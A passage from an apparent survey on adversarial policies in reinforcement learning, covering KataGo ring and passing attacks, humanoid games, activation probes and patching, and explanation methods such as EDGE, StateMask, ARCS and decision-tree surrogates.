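The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games as White, but none of the programs worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move, and on average they finished behind on points. The trained adversary did better against search. It won 15% of games when KataGo searched eight positions per move, and 88% when it accurately simulated KataGo's search while choosing its own moves. When KataGo had to follow the passing rule, only the mirror program won any games, and it won very rarely.

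So these four descriptions omit part of the adversary's strategy, possibly the secure corner, the arrangement of the scattered stones or the timing of the pass. Testing a program with these elements added one at a time could show which.

A similar test in the humanoid games could use a scripted blocker that lies down in the adversary's most common posture. This would show whether the posture alone is enough to beat the victim.

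### Random changes to a robot's own actions

Masking and passing rules require a guess about what matters, whereas Kekić and colleagues learn it by making many small random changes. At each step of a run, they add a random amount to a trained policy's chosen action, and they record the run's total reward. They then fit a simplified model in which a single summary of the run explains the differences in reward. A map of the random changes shows when a push in a certain direction would have raised the reward.

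The method was tested on a pendulum that a motor must swing upright. One policy performed worse when the pendulum swung up anticlockwise than clockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over in one direction at the top, and the map showed that extra torque the other way, particularly towards the end of a run, would improve its results. In simulated table tennis, the method linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early and to balls that landed near the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the findings about ball position.

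For a motor-driven pendulum, a random addition to the torque acts just like a push from a disturbance adversary. The map thus suggests where and in which direction an adversary should push. Training an adversary would test this prediction, but Kekić and colleagues did not attack their policies. Small independent changes also mainly produce behaviour close to normal, so the map could miss a weakness that appears only after a coordinated series of pushes. Random pushes, for instance, never toppled the four-legged robot that the learned adversary of Shi and colleagues toppled every time.

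## Readings from inside the networks

Masking established that the fallen blocker beats the runner through what the runner observes, but not why the runner's network turns those observations into a stumble. To find out, researchers have looked at the network's activations. In a small network without memory, an observation $o$ passes through two layers,

$$h_1 = \phi(W_1 o + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \phi(W_2 h_1 + b_2),$$

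where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network then computes its action from $h_2$. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every entry of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The entries have no labels, however, so the difficulty lies in working out what they represent.

### How unusual the victim's activations are

Gleave and colleagues recorded two layers of 64 numbers each and joined them into one vector of 128 numbers per time step. To measure how typical a vector is of ordinary play, they used a Gaussian mixture model. A Gaussian is a bell curve, which in many dimensions becomes an ellipsoidal cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that sets its width in every direction. A mixture model adds up several such clouds:

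$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where the weights $\rho_k$ sum to 1. Fitting the model means adjusting the clouds until they give a high density to the recorded vectors. After that, $\log p(h)$ scores any new vector, and a low score means that similar vectors were rare in the data.

A Gaussian mixture model with too few components misses structure in the data, and one with too many overfits. Gleave and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 components and chose 20 with full covariance matrices. This choice did best in most games, both on held-out timesteps and on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The model is large, since each covariance matrix in 128 dimensions has 8,256 free parameters.

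They recorded 20,000 steps of the victim's play against each opponent and fitted the model to the victim's activations against one normal opponent. The adversary induced the least likely activations, and the random opponent induced only slightly more likely ones. Activations against normal opponents from other training runs were almost as likely as those from held-out play against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where unfamiliar normal wrestlers induced activations as unlikely as those from random play.

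Unusual activations are therefore a poor way to detect an attack. In Sumo Humans, any threshold that flagged the random opponent would also flag ordinary wrestlers the victim had not met before. Unusual activations also do not make a victim lose by themselves. The runner's activations are almost as unusual against the random blocker, which hardly ever stops the runner, as they are against the adversary.

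Part of the trouble is that the score measures how rare an activation is rather than how much it affects the action. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of about 1 and another has a standard deviation of about 0.01. A shift of 0.1 in the second is ten standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 50, while a shift of 3 in the first lowers it by only 4.5. If the action depends only on the first activation, the shift that has no effect on the action lowers the log-likelihood about eleven times as much as the shift that can change it.

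It is also hard to tell whether the victim's unusual activations cause its fall or result from it. The victim's network receives readings from the victim's joints, so a runner that is already falling will have unusual activations whatever made it fall. Scoring only the steps before the runner loses its balance would help, but Gleave and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Maps of the activations

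Gleave and colleagues also drew the activations as points on a page, using a method called t-SNE. The method tries to keep neighbours together. For each vector $x_i$ it computes how strongly every other vector counts as a neighbour,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the method picks each $\sigma_i$ to match it. It then places one point on the page for each vector and moves the points until their closeness matches these neighbour strengths as well as possible.

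The plots show 5,000 steps against each opponent. For one of the kickers in Kick and Defend, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and a normal goalkeeper form clearly separate groups. The adversary's points are the most scattered, and the normal goalkeeper's are the least.

The scatter is weak evidence, because t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ to the local spacing. If two groups of vectors are far apart and have the same shape, but the distances inside one are ten times as large, t-SNE makes $\sigma_i$ ten times as large for that group. The neighbour strengths are then the same, and the plot can show two groups of equal size. The spread of activations is better measured in the original 128 dimensions.

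Separate groups of activations are not very informative either. The kicker's input includes the goalkeeper's joint positions, so a contorted goalkeeper and a standing one will almost inevitably produce different activations. The separation confirms that the kicker's network responds to the difference in posture, but not that this response makes the kick fail.

Gleave and colleagues tried eight perplexity values between 5 and 1,000 and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture with a moderate number of distinct clusters. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the clusters look clear partly because of this choice.

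### Reading one quantity with a linear probe

Mixture models and t-SNE treat the activation vector as a whole. A linear probe looks for one particular quantity in it, such as the tilt of a robot's body. The researcher freezes the network, records activations $h$ together with the true value $y$, and finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ for which $w \cdot h + b$ comes closest to $y$. The usual measure of success is

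$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

*SleepWalking* (2026) applied probes layer by layer to controllers for a humanoid and for the four-legged Unitree Go1, both of which walk without seeing the terrain. In the second hidden layer, a probe recovered the direction of gravity relative to the body with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid. Terrain was harder to recover. The controllers are trained to reconstruct the terrain, and on the Go1 the probes recovered these reconstructions better than the true values. The $R^2$ for the true position of a step edge was negative, meaning the probe did worse than guessing the average.

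Probes could be useful for studying attacks on sensors. When an adversary feeds a robot a false orientation, researchers could use a probe to track the tilt represented in the controller's activations and compare it with the robot's real tilt. If the gap grew before the robot fell, that would suggest the attack works by corrupting the controller's internal estimate.

A high score can still be misleading when the probe is fitted to few steps. With 128 activations and a constant, a probe has 129 adjustable numbers, so it can generally match any target exactly on 129 steps or fewer, even random noise. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) notes more generally that an unrestricted rule can memorise any finite sample of distinct continuous vectors. The remedy is to score the probe on data that was not used to fit it, preferably from other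 runs, since neighbouring steps of the same run are nearly identical.

Low probe scores are also hard to interpret, because the network may encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Under attack, a probe fitted to normal play may fail either because the victim no longer encodes the quantity or because the probe's weights do not apply to such unusual activations.

Even a reliable probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it. Probing identifies correlations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a causal claim requires changing the activations.

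### Two channels in KataGo

The most specific reading of an attacked network comes from Go. Each layer of KataGo's network has 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid with one number per board point. To find where in the network the misjudgement of rings arises, Wang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring.

They used three pairs of positions. One pair started from a simple position made by hand, one from a game that their expert had played against KataGo, and one from a game played by the ring adversary. To break the ring, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one point. These changes did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

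They also compared nine successive versions of the network, of which only the last two had trained on ring positions. All nine responded to a ring position in much the same way up to about layer 11. The newest version then began to diverge, and the difference became pronounced around layers 16 to 22.

At layer 26, the differences were concentrated in two or three channels, where they covered the whole board. The same channels stood out whether Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and broke the ring, or kept the position fixed and switched to the newest network. The differences were fainter when the ring was in no danger. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

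This is better evidence than the humanoid analysis because the control shows that the channels don't react to just any small change. The agreement between the two comparisons is also hard to attribute to chance. But the sample is only three pairs of positions, and Wang and colleagues note that the networks already differ in earlier layers, so the two channels may only be passing on a wrong result computed elsewhere in the network.

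David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed what that earlier error might be. Information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network cannot detect that it has returned to a stone already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe, which would explain why the encirclement in a ring game goes unanswered for so long. The proposal does not obviously fit KataGo's design, though, because a separate algorithm already supplies liberty counts as part of the network's input.

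One version of the idea attributes the problem to the convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. It was also vulnerable to ring attacks, so convolution alone cannot be the cause. Multiple counting could still occur in another form. A probe for liberty counts would test this, because if multiple counting occurs, the probe's counts should be too high for rings and correct for other groups.

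### Changing activations instead of reading them

Wang and colleagues suggested targeted interventions on the layer 26 channels but did not carry any out. Tseng and colleagues later tried further training and a different type of network as defences, but neither alters individual channels. The link between these channels and the ring weakness therefore remains a correlation.

The standard test is activation patching. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, and saves the activations. A third run uses the corrupted input again, but at one chosen place $\ell$ the researcher swaps in the activation from the clean run. The effect is

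$$\mathcal{M}(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - \mathcal{M}(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is some measure of the output. For KataGo, the position with the broken ring would be the clean input, the intact ring the corrupted one, and $\mathcal{M}$ the estimated chance of winning. If the two channels cause the misjudgement, copying them across should lower KataGo's estimate for a ring that is about to die.

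*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can mislead because the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, or because a network may have several redundant routes to the same behaviour. The KataGo pairs would limit the first problem because they differ so little. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including that patching restores the behaviour, silencing the component destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For KataGo, one would also want to check that changing the channels does not weaken its ordinary play.

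Such work is feasible on strong game programs. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found a very small set of components in Leela Zero, another Go program, that are causally responsible for its judgement of ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a stone far away can decide the outcome. The paper also found that Leela Zero stores information along the top edge of the board about the probability of passing. A similar search in KataGo might show why it passes too early against the passing adversary.

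*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) summarises comparable results for other games. In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, probes found the best move several turns ahead, and patching showed that the output depends on this information in some positions. In a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, probes predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance, and changing the probed activations changed its later actions.

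### What each player predicted

Some of a network's numbers can be read without a probe because training gave them a meaning. The value output, for example, estimates the chance of winning. KataGo's network and the adversaries' networks all produce this output, so comparing the estimates shows how differently the players evaluated the same game.

When KataGo passed too early against the passing adversary, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. Just before the end of the same 250 games, the adversary estimated its own chance at 98.6%, and it won 98.8% of them. The two estimates add up to almost 200%, though only one side can win. The adversary's score predictions had a mean squared error of 3.18, which corresponds to an error of less than 2 points, while KataGo's had a mean squared error of 49,742, or about 223 points.

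The adversary's network is the same type as KataGo's, so networks of this type can clearly evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo fails because the games look nothing like those it played against itself in training. The adversary had trained on this kind of game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning against the ring adversary usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error with the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the actual result. A player that gives itself a 99% chance and loses has a cross-entropy of 4.6, compared with 0.69 if it had given itself an even chance. In games that KataGo lost, its average cross-entropy remained high until 40 to 50 moves from the end. In some games its estimate also swung widely before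 settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimates changed slowly and were less confident.

These value outputs show when the error occurs, which the game records alone could not, but they do not show which feature of the position KataGo misjudges. They help only in hindsight, because during the game a mistaken 99% estimate looks the same as a correct one.

### Adversaries that read the victim's network

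An adversary can also make use of the victim's activations itself. Casper and colleagues tested how much this helps in a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They first trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, half of that against a scripted opponent and half against another trained agent. Then they froze the targets and trained four kinds of adversary against them. All four received the image of the pitch, and some received extra numbers from the target's network at every step:

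| Adversary | What it read from the target |
|---|---|
| Control | nothing |
| Action and value | the probabilities of the target's 19 possible actions, and its estimate of how well it would do |
| Latent | the activations of the last layer before the action |
| Full | all of these |

The value estimate should help because the game is nearly zero-sum, so the target's expected return is roughly the negative of the adversary's. All three informed adversaries learned faster than the control and ended up stronger, by margins unlikely to arise by chance (one-sided $p$ of 0.006 for the action and value adversary, and 0.00002 or less for the other two). The two that read the activations did best and account for the tenfold reduction in training steps.

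So the activations contain something useful to an attacker beyond the target's next action and its estimate of the outcome. Casper and colleagues did not investigate what it is. One could feed the adversary only part of the activations and see which parts it needs to keep winning. Those parts would be good places to look first for the target's weakness.

Casper and colleagues trained simulated HalfCheetah robots against adversaries that altered their motor commands. In one version, the adversaries could also read the robots' activations. They trained 50 robots of each type, kept the best 25, and tested them under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Adversarial training improved robustness, but the robots whose adversaries had read their activations did no better than the others. This may be because the robot's network keeps changing as the two train in turns, so the adversary has to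 relearn what the activations mean.

### The adversary's own network

Almost all of this research examines the victim's network. That is reasonable when the aim is to repair the victim, but whether the adversary follows a strategy is a question about the adversary's own network. The value outputs in Go are the closest thing to a reading of an adversary's network. Probing or patching experiments on networks trained to attack are hard to find, in both robotics and games.

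Researchers have recently applied several methods for interpreting a network's internals to ordinary control policies, in some cases to describe a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains a circuit as a set of components that work together across layers to produce a particular behaviour. Describing a circuit therefore requires finding how its components affect one another, as well as what single activations represent. For the Sokoban network, researchers have traced channels that store the planned path in each direction and extend it from both ends.

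Research on robot controllers is mostly at an earlier stage, in which researchers silence parts of the network and observe the effect. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) did this to a humanoid controller with one part that encodes the state of the body and another that supplies task-specific adjustments. With the adjustments set to zero, the robot kept its balance and spontaneously stood, walked or broke into short runs. With the body encoding set to zero, it fell within a few control steps in nearly every run. As with masked observations, the artificial value itself may account for some of the falls. The first result is more convincing, since an odd input is unlikely to produce good balance by accident.

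The parts of a network are easier to identify when they are designed in advance. The simulated rat in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) has a controller modelled on known circuits for walking, and silencing particular cell types in it reproduced gait changes known from biology. An adversary with a similar design, for instance with separate parts for choosing the time and the direction of a push, might be much easier to interpret than a general-purpose network, but it might also be weaker.

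For networks without such parts, a common tool is the sparse autoencoder. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them, in the hope that each direction stands for one quantity. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used 2,048 directions, with at most 64 active at a time, to look for patterns associated with success and failure in 500 runs of robot policies that follow instructions in everyday language. Training a sparse autoencoder on an adversary's network would require both failed and successful attacks, so that directions linked to success stand out.

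The ring adversary would be a good first case, because the game records don't show whether it is already planning a ring when it places its small group at about move 20. One could train a probe to predict where the ring will form from the activations at move 20, then test it on games it had not seen. If the probe succeeded, one could alter those activations, and it would be strong evidence of a plan if the ring moved to match. If the probe failed, the simpler account, in which training rewarded each stage separately, would become more likely.

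## Automatic explanations in the form of key moments, rules and formulas

People produced the descriptions of adversaries so far by watching games, reading plots or comparing activations. Several methods instead compute an explanation from recorded play. Some score how much each moment or input contributed to the outcome. Others replace the policy with a decision tree, an equation or a logical formula that a person can read. Most of their developers worked with ordinary agents, so it is often unclear how well these methods would explain an adversary.

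### Scoring the moments that decide a game

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, set out to find the time steps that contribute most to a game's final result. Their method needs the states, actions and final rewards of many recorded games, but no access to the agent's network. It fits a model that predicts the final reward, in four stages:

1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions in order and produces a vector $h_t$ for each step.
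2. A small network converts the last of these vectors into a vector $e$ that summarises the whole game.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, assigns a number $f_t$ to each step. Two steps tend to receive similar numbers if their vectors $h$ are similar or if they come from games with similar summaries $e$.
4. A linear model predicts the final reward as $\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$.

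Training adjusts all four parts together until the predictions fit the recorded rewards. The weights $w_t$ are the explanation, and the steps with the largest weights count as the most important. When the only possible outcomes are a win and a loss, the model has a separate set of weights for each.

The weights are the same for every game, so a step's importance depends on its position in the game. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the highest-weighted ones. Shared weights suit games that start and unfold alike. They would suit a walking robot less well, since step 40 may fall at a different point of the stride in each run.

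The model is fitted to unaltered recordings, so it can pick out steps that accompany a loss without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss perfectly, but the mistake that put the agent out of position must have come earlier.

Guo and colleagues therefore test whether the highlighted steps matter. They take the $K$ most important steps of a recorded game and find the longest unbroken run among them, of length $l$. They replay the game up to that run, substitute random actions during it, and then let the agent's policy finish the game. If the game has $T$ steps and the final reward changes by $d$, the fidelity score is

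$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. A lower score is better. If random actions during 10 steps of a 200-step game turn a win into a loss, the score is $\log 0.05 \approx -3.0$. If it takes 40 steps, the score is only about $-1.6$. A run of steps that merely accompanies a loss does badly on this test, because random actions after the ball is out of reach change nothing.

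EDGE had the best fidelity of the methods tested in Pong, You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend. It was then used to attack the agents. The attack took the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 games the agent had won, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 35 in You Shall Not Pass and 43 in Kick and Defend.

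The figure for You Shall Not Pass is less impressive than it looks, because the runner also lost between 29 and 34 points when four other explanation methods chose the steps. The runner may simply be easy to upset with 30 random actions. The comparison lacks a control in which the 30 steps are chosen at random, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the explanation.

### Blinding the runner at the flagged steps

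Those tests used ordinary agents, but Guo and colleagues also applied EDGE to a runner facing an adversarial blocker that falls to the ground. In a game the runner lost, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps during the blocker's fall. In a game the runner won, the blocker moved similarly, but those steps had low weights. Guo and colleagues concluded that the runner had been less distracted in the game it won.

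That conclusion goes beyond the weights, which show which steps help to predict the result but don't directly show what the runner's network responds to. But it led to a useful experiment, in which hiding the blocker from the runner only at the steps EDGE had flagged in lost games raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points. Using the steps flagged by the other four methods raised it by 9 to 25 points.

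Hiding the blocker throughout the game, as Gleave and colleagues did, lets the runner win almost every time. The new result adds that much of the harm seems to come through the runner's observations at particular moments. Since longer blinding helps the runner more, the comparison between the five methods is only fair if each one blinded the runner for the same number of steps. Brief blinding might also hurt the runner less than constant blinding does against a normal blocker, but Guo and colleagues don't report this.

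EDGE flags steps but does not describe what happens at them. Guo and colleagues wrote the description "intentionally falling on the ground" themselves after looking at the pictures. The method narrows the search for a strategy to a few moments, which could save researchers a good deal of work if they then masked one limb at a time at those moments.

### Learning which actions can be random

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for important moments by randomising some of the agent's actions as it plays. A second network, the mask, learns to choose at every step whether the agent acts normally or at random, without lowering the agent's performance. The steps it does not randomise are the important ones.

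*RICE* (2024) simplifies the mask's training. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the mask on the agent's usual reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ each time the mask replaces the agent's action with a random one. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there. Randomising a step increases the mask's total reward only if it lowers the agent's expected reward by less than $\alpha$, so the important states are those where a random action would lower it by more than $\alpha$. With a larger bonus, fewer states count as important.

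The list of key moments can be incomplete. Suppose a walker can recover from a stumble at either of two moments. The mask can randomise the walker's actions at one of them without causing a fall, but not at both, so it will mark only one as important, and which one may depend on chance in training. An adversary that prevented recovery only at the marked moment would fail, because the walker could still recover at the other.

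Cheng and colleagues report better fidelity than earlier methods, and they use the masks to attack agents and patch their errors. They explain ordinary agents, but the same procedure could be applied to an adversary and would help explain the fallen blocker. If the mask could randomise most of the blocker's movements without reducing its wins, those movements would need no explanation.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the mask's goal in a system called ARCS. Their mask chooses a limited number of states in which random actions reduce the victim's reward as much as possible. They tested it in three simulated humanoid games and three highway driving tasks, and included the control that was missing from the EDGE attack:

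| Task | Victim's failure rate, undisturbed | Random actions at random states | Random actions at chosen states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Merging onto a highway | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving a highway | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Responding to a cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Random actions at the chosen states added 23 to 35 points to the failure rate, while the same number at random states added only 3 to 6. So a few states matter far more than the rest. However, the mask learned to find exactly these states, and a real opponent cannot force its victim to act at random but has to provoke a bad action through its own movements.

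Jiang and colleagues therefore trained adversaries further, with an extra reward in the critical states for causing a large change in the victim's action with a small change in its observation. The success rate of their strongest adversaries rose by 3 to 7 points. Knowing the critical states helps an adversary, but much less than one might conclude from the table.

ARCS also produces a readable reward function for the adversary, written by the language model GPT-4o. In each round, GPT-4o proposes four candidates, ARCS trains an adversary on each, and GPT-4o selects the best one as the starting point for the next round. Four rounds were enough. The final function for Sumo Humans rewards the adversary for standing upright, controlling the ring and destabilising its opponent, and shifts its emphasis from stability to aggression as the adversary wins more often.

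Anyone can read this text, but it only describes what the adversary was rewarded for, as do the bonuses for shaking a robot that Shi and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues describe the rewards as tailored to each victim's weaknesses, but the language model is never told how the victim fails. In the first round it receives only a description of the task and its variables, and later rounds add training statistics such as the success rate over time. Any tailoring therefore comes from selecting the rewards that worked. The adversaries won more often than those trained with two earlier methods (80% against 51% and 74% in You Shall Not Pass), but the reward function does not show how they won.

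### Ranking inputs by the damage they do

A moment is easier to interpret if we also know which input was decisive. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024) ranks both moments and inputs in CyberStrike, a network-defence game built for the purpose. The agent controls four blue hackers and must reach a target in a red network. Some red nodes defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended node is out of the game. The agent doesn't know at the start which nodes defend which, but one hacker can eavesdrop to find out.

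Their procedure changes one number in the agent's observation at one step. They use a standard method to compute, from the agent's network, the change most likely to bring about a chosen action. If the agent's action changes, they simulate the rest of the game without further interference and compare the ending with that of the undisturbed game. Averaging over many games gives a score for every input and every time step. One measure is the number of red nodes that survive, which a red attacker wants to maximise.

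Eight of the ten most damaging inputs described which red nodes defend others. The most damaging one records whether node 3 defends node 2. An agent that doesn't know about this defence may attack node 2 directly and lose a hacker, instead of dealing with node 3 first. This ranking is close to a human-readable strategy, since an attacker could follow the instruction "hide the defence of node 2". It is readable because the inputs already have meanings, whereas the same ranking for a humanoid would produce a list of joint angles.

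Altering this entry at steps 0 and 1 lowered the average number of surviving red nodes, so the attack helped its victim. The attack did the most damage at steps 10 and 15. Every attack in the comparison changed the agent's action, so a changed action alone is a poor measure of harm.

Bissey and colleagues computed these alterations one at a time and did not train an adversary. They avoided combinations because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the length of the chain of alterations. A ranking of single changes can miss attacks that need several in combination, such as those on the competition-winning ANYmal controller, where no single kind of attack was enough.

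### Fitting trees and equations to recorded actions

Methods that produce rules start from the same kind of recording. The researcher lists the states a policy visited and the action it took in each, then fits a simple model that predicts the action from the state. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to make this prediction, while a regression uses a weighted sum. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the simple model a surrogate.

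Some recent work adds Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to show which features of a state drive the policy's choice. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(C)$ is the policy's output when only the features in $C$ are known. The formula reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. To find $v(C)$, one averages the policy's outputs over the states it actually visits that share the known features. This avoids false readings like those that the masked runner received.

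In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to choose the training data for the surrogates. They grouped states with similar Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions and found one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. They recorded the policy's action in each boundary state and fitted the surrogate to those actions. The Atari game MsPacman has nine actions, which gives 36 boundary states, a very small sample for a policy that plays whole games.

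*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops this selection and fits the surrogates to every state visited in 1,000 games, using the Shapley values only to annotate the result. Decision trees matched the returns of two MsPacman agents almost exactly. A third agent took the same action throughout, so every surrogate copied it perfectly. A high agreement score therefore means little without knowing how varied the policy's actions were.

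How easy a decision tree is to understand depends on its features. In the Atari games, a neural network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the first test in a typical tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow such a tree but learns little about the agent's strategy. In LunarLander, where a simulated craft must land gently, the features are speeds, angles and leg contacts, so the tests make physical sense.

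Both papers studied only ordinary agents with a fixed list of actions. One of their negative results, that linear regression did badly, would probably not carry over to a pushing adversary. The regression failed because it treated the action numbers as quantities, as if action 7 lay between actions 6 and 8. A force is a real quantity, and the worst push in the linear games was exactly a linear function of the state.

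### A pushing adversary as a two-branch tree

The papers score a surrogate by how often it chooses the same action as the original policy and by how well it performs in that policy's place. For an adversary, performance means damage to the victim. The two scores can differ widely.

An adversary pushes a walking robot left or right at every step, always with the same force. Each run has ten steps. During the first nine, the robot has both feet on the ground and leans right as often as left. It recovers from any push during these steps. At the tenth step, it stands on its right foot and leans right. A push to the left then topples it, but a push to the right has no effect. The adversary pushes in the direction of the lean for nine steps, then pushes left at the tenth. The robot falls in all 100 recorded runs.

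A decision tree with two branches can test only one condition. If it tests which way the robot leans, the best rule is "push right if the robot leans right, otherwise push left". If it tests whether the robot is standing on one foot, the rule that makes the robot fall is "push left if it is on one foot, otherwise push right". A third rule has no condition and always pushes left.

| Rule | Pushes that match the adversary's | Robots toppled |
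|---|---|---|
| Push towards the lean | 900 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 |
| Push left on one foot, otherwise right | 550 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Always push left | 550 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |

A program that maximises agreement will choose the lean rule, which predicts nine pushes out of ten but never topples the robot, because it gets the pushes that matter wrong. Agreement is misleading here because most of the record consists of the adversary's first nine pushes, which are harmless but carry no penalty. If the adversary were penalised for using force, as in the work of Long and colleagues, it would have reason to stop making these pushes, and agreement would become more informative.

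The damage score has the opposite weakness. It cannot distinguish the other two rules because both topple every robot, even though neither describes the adversary's first nine pushes. Always pushing left is the simplest way to beat this victim, but the adversary does not do this. A tree with three branches could test both conditions and score perfectly on both measures, but a real adversary might need a tree too large to read.

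Such disagreements also occur with real agents. For one LunarLander agent in *ReShap*, a decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. A surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return is clearly behaving differently from the agent. Likewise, a rule that toppled more robots than the adversary would be a better attack, but it would describe the adversary's behavior less accurately. In the 2025 Atari experiments, one surrogate agreed with its agent in 82.9% of states and performed poorly, while another agreed in 54.7% and outperformed its agent.

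Small errors can also add up. A surrogate's first mistake takes the game into a state that the original policy might never have reached and that the recording doesn't cover. In LunarLander, a linear regression surrogate crashed the craft for this reason. The usual remedy is to run the surrogate, record what the original policy would do in each state the surrogate reaches, and add those states and actions to the data. This requires only a trained adversary and a simulator.

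*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) combines the two scores in one training goal. It uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, the difference between the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the expected return from following the original policy. The surrogate learns both to imitate the original action probabilities and to avoid actions with a strongly negative advantage. The motivating example is trading, where most decisions hardly affect the profit and a few coincide with large price changes.

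In the invented example, a push in either direction during the first nine steps has an advantage of zero, since the adversary can still topple the robot at the tenth. If a fall is worth 1, a push to the right at the tenth step has an advantage of −1. The lean rule now correctly looks bad, but the imitation term still counts all ten steps, so the result depends on how the terms are weighted.

Dispoto and colleagues derive their training goal from a lower bound on the surrogate's performance. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound subtracts the squared difference between the two policies, multiplied by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma)^3)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this multiplier is 495,000, while no return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing useful unless the policies are nearly identical. It is better understood as a reason for choosing this training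 goal. They tested the method on standard control tasks and trading, with no adversaries.

### Formulas that describe a sequence of events

A tree chooses each action from the current state alone, so it cannot easily express a plan such as "lure the group into a ring, surround it, then capture it". Temporal logic can express such plans because it combines true-or-false statements about single moments with operators such as "at some later time", "at every later time" and "until".

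Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, fitted such formulas to play in the video game StarCraft II, using 1,000 games each from a trained agent, a hand-written expert program and a player that acted at random. The player's army had to destroy an enemy command centre, and could first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. One of these buildings supplied aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down.

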